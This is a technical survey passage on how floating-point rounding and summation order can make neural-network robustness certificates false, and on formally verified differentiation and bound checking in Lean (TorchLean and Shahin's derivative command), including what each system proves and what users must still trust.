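Jia and Rinard were the first to search systematically for cases where rounding makes a robustness proof false, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two robustly trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10. They darkened each test image until the verifier could barely prove it robust, so that a tiny error could change the answer.

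They did this for 32 images from each dataset and tested five of PyTorch's ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the running network's classification, although the verifier had ruled this out. Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Looser verifiers have some protection against false certificates. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for the darkened images. But Jia and Rinard could still get false certificates from CROWN when they chose the network's weights themselves. They also warn that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary is not a reliable fix, because a network can magnify its rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found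 false certificates for unaltered test images as well.

The order of additions matters as much as the precision. For example, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives the exact answer, 2, without rounding, so an interval analysis that follows this order returns [2, 2]. A graphics processor might instead add 1 to 2²⁴ first. That sum needs 25 binary digits, one more than the format can hold, so the processor rounds it back to 2²⁴. It loses the other 1 in the same way, and the result is 0.

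In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed network may return. They prove that interval, linear and zonotope methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Even if an analyser accounts for its own rounding errors, as one version of DeepJ does, its bounds still depend on an assumption about the order in which the program adds numbers.

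To test this, they modified a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its additions. One modified network, run in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on such networks. All eight detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest order-dependent network, but each missed it for at least some images in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest order-dependent one. The failure on the hardest order-dependent network is less worrying in practice, because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried.

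### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Most of these failures involve inputs or networks built to cause them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for failures in three ordinarily trained image classifiers. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that comes with a formal proof and computes in exact fractions. It certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than a Lipschitz constant times the size of the permitted change.

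False certificates existed for all three networks, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

However, the certifier does not check that the rounding errors are tiny. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network made at least 370 certificates (7.9%) false.

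Murray fixes this by requiring a larger lead, which must also exceed a bound on the rounding errors at every permitted input, not just at the image itself. A Lipschitz constant alone can't account for these errors, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 network.

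A verifier can also be made sound in practice if the network always runs the same way, because bound propagation then only has to follow the actual order of operations, precision and rounding rules. *TAO* (2025) notes that making graphics processors run this way takes considerable engineering work and slows them down.

### One graph for every purpose

TorchLean, the system by George and colleagues that puts tensor shapes into types, avoids the export step by using one definition of the network for everything. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so a bug in the code that searches for proofs can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

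The user writes a network in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean turns it into a computation graph. This is a numbered list of operations in which each one uses only earlier results. The earlier example y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows how one graph serves several purposes:

| Use of the graph | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network | x = 1.5 | y = 2.5 |
| Differentiate it backwards | x = 1.5 | slope 1 |
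| Bound it with intervals | x in [0.5, 1.5] | y in [0.5, 3] |
| Bound it with lines | x in [0.5, 1.5] | y ≤ x + 1 ≤ 2.5 |

The graph must also match the program. George and colleagues proved that the translation preserves results for simple forward programs, but they have not yet proved this for every program a user can write. TorchLean can also run operations one by one, as PyTorch does, and George and colleagues proved that every such run matches some graph in both values and gradients. A graph can't contain a loop or a branch that depends on the data, so the user has to write out loops for a fixed number of steps.

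### The reverse-mode theorem

For a graph G with input x, the central theorem about derivatives is

backprop(G, x, s) = J(G, x)ᵀ · s.

Here J is the Jacobian, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and s gives a weight to each output. If the only output is a loss, then s = 1 and the right-hand side is the gradient. The theorem has three conditions:

- The graph is finite and has no cycles, and all its shapes fit together.
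- The arithmetic is exact.
- Each operation's own backward rule is correct at the values it receives.

George and colleagues proved the third condition at every input for operations such as matrix multiplication, convolution, tanh and softmax. For others it holds only at some inputs, which must be nonzero for ReLU, positive for a logarithm, and unequal for the maximum of two numbers. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, where TorchLean uses a fixed convention. It also does not cover pooling layers or complete GPT-style models.

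The proof first relates the backward run to a forward run. If a forward run computes J·d for a direction d, then the dot product of its outputs with s must equal the dot product of the backward result with d. For example, y = x₁·x₂ + x₁ has derivatives 6 and 2 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. For d = (1, −1), the forward run gives 6 − 2 = 4. With s = 1, the backward run gives (6, 2), and its dot product with d is also 4.

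The dot-product test checks the same identity at individual points, and both modes can pass it if they share the same wrong derivative. The second part of the proof excludes this possibility by checking each operation's rule against the mathematical definition of a derivative, then using the chain rule to extend the result to the whole graph.

Pen-and-paper correctness proofs for automatic differentiation, such as Mazza and Pagani's, cover recursion and branches that TorchLean's graphs exclude, but they have not been machine-checked against an implementation. TorchLean's theorem also covers only first derivatives. To bound an equation's residual, TorchLean uses separate rules for second derivatives instead of differentiating the backward pass.

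### Checking another verifier's work

Finding tight bounds takes much more computation than checking them, so TorchLean can leave the search to an outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The verifier returns a certificate containing a range for each neuron's input, the slopes α of the lower lines and the resulting linear bounds. The certificate may also mark certain neurons as always active or always inactive. A Lean program then recomputes each bound in the graph from the earlier ones.

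Suppose we want to certify that the example network never exceeds 2.6 on [0.5, 1.5]. The certificate might give the range [−0.5, 0.5] for x − 1 and the slope α = 1. The checker recomputes the range, confirms that α lies between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the bound y ≤ x + 1 ≤ 2.5. If the certificate instead listed the second neuron as always inactive, the checker would reject it, because x − 1 can be as high as 0.5. A poor choice of α between 0 and 1 loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

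A branch-and-bound certificate lists the parts into which the verifier split the region. The checker must confirm the bound on each part and confirm that the parts cover the whole region.

### What users still have to trust

George and colleagues state which parts of TorchLean rest on proofs and which do not:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| First derivatives and interval bounds for supported operations | Proof in Lean |
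| Translation from program to graph | Proof in Lean for simple forward programs |
| Bounds from outside verifiers | Recomputation by a Lean program |
| Conversion of ONNX files | Trust in a Python script |
| Code for graphics processors | Tests and stated assumptions |
| Agreement between the model of 32-bit arithmetic and real hardware | Assumption |

TorchLean can run large operations through CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. Lean's kernel can't inspect this code, so a theorem about the graph applies to such a run only if the CUDA code computes what the graph specifies. For example, George and colleagues prove that a mathematical description of FlashAttention, a fast method for computing a common language-model operation, gives the same result as the standard formula, but they don't verify the CUDA code that implements it.

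TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point numbers. George and colleagues proved that each basic operation in the model returns the exact result, rounded, provided that nothing overflows or becomes invalid. Real hardware may depart from this model by reordering sums, replacing very small numbers with zero, or rounding once instead of twice when it multiplies and then adds. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't fix the results of functions such as tanh, so two machines that follow it can return different results.

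### What TorchLean can do so far

In the evaluation, the approach worked on small problems. A classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and Lean certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Checks took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The classifier is linear, so it has no uncertain neurons, which are the hard part of most verification problems.

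A harder test used 30 competition-style properties of networks for handwritten digits:

| Source of the bounds | Properties proved | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in Lean | 0 | 6.05 |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 22.60 |
| CROWN in Lean with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 |

Lean proved fewer than half of the properties that the outside verifier proved. A Lean program recomputed the bounds for these results in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which the kernel can't verify, so the kernel didn't check a complete proof of the bounds.

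One step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact, bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. The slowdown comes from simulating each operation in software, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to check a proof.

### A separate proof for every derivative

Shahin's differentiation command, also written in Lean, returns each derivative with its domain (the condition under which it is valid) and a new proof, so it doesn't depend on a proof about the differentiator.

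For log(3/x), the command starts with the outermost operation. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains a theorem that the derivative of log f is f′/f wherever f is not zero. Here f is 3/x, and the quotient rule gives its derivative as

(0·x − 3·1)/x² = −3/x², if x ≠ 0.

Dividing this by 3/x gives

(−3/x²)/(3/x) = −1/x.

The two theorems require 3/x ≠ 0 and x ≠ 0. Mathlib defines 3/0 as 0, so these conditions are equivalent. While the command searches, it leaves gaps in the proof for the conditions. It then joins the conditions into the domain and uses the domain to fill the gaps. The kernel then checks the finished proof.

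This domain includes negative numbers, for which log(3/x) has no real value in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, while PyTorch returns "not a number". The theorem is true, but a user who overlooks the difference could apply it to a program that fails.

Shahin's 500 random test functions combine arithmetic, powers, logarithms, sines, cosines and tangents. The command took a median of 0.18 seconds and a maximum of 1.9 seconds per function. An index that selects theorems by the outermost operation made the search 8.6 times faster for the median function. Without the index, the search exceeded Lean's limit on computation for 12 functions.

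A domain can be smaller than necessary. Mathlib treats 1/(x − x) as the constant 0, but the command requires x − x ≠ 0. No x satisfies this, so the certificate is true but useless. This happened with one of the 500 test functions, whose formula contained the factor 84 + (−84).

### Proofs about tools and proofs about results

Proof assistants could differentiate formulas long before either project. Shahin lists tools in HOL4, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) that prove a derivative correct but leave the user to establish conditions such as x ≠ 0. Other researchers used Coq to verify O∂yssée, an AD tool for Fortran, on part of the language. The approaches compare as follows:

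| Approach | What the proof covers | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | Reverse mode, once for all supported graphs | Tensor operations with many inputs |
| Shahin's command | One derivative at a time, with its domain | Formulas in one variable, without branches |
| Tools in HOL4, Isabelle and Coq | One derivative at a time, with conditions left to the user | Formulas |
| O∂yssée proof | The AD tool, once | Part of Fortran |

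Proving the tool itself correct adds no work to each run, which suits training because every step needs a new gradient. But developers must extend the proof whenever they add an operation. Proving each result separately takes time on every use, though developers can change the search method freely because the kernel checks every result.

Shahin's command also finds the conditions on the input by itself, whereas TorchLean's theorem requires someone to show that they hold at the given point. The command can't yet handle functions with more than one input, such as a network with a million parameters. Both systems prove their derivatives correct for exact real numbers, so neither proof bounds the rounding error in a computed derivative. Shahin didn't time the older tools, so it is hard to compare their speed with the command's.

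### Do the proofs cost too much?

A common objection to formal proofs is that they take too much expert time. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In TorchLean, each new operation needs a definition, a shape rule, a proof of its derivative, sound bounds and a treatment of rounding, and PyTorch has far more operations than TorchLean.

AI can now do much of this work. An expert at the verification company Galois found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed someone to manage the project. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models especially well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then has to try again.

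In Murray's work on rounding, for example, generative AI helped develop the ideas and the formal proof in Rocq, while Murray checked the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems.

Such help weakens the objection only where it concerns writing proofs. People must still decide what to prove, and the kernel can't detect that Mathlib's logarithm differs from PyTorch's. They must also connect the proof to the code that runs. Murray proved the new method correct in Rocq, but the certifier in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof.

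Training code would be especially hard to verify in full. A proof about a gradient computed on a GPU would have to cover thousands of threads and bound the numerical error for every order in which the GPU may add their results.
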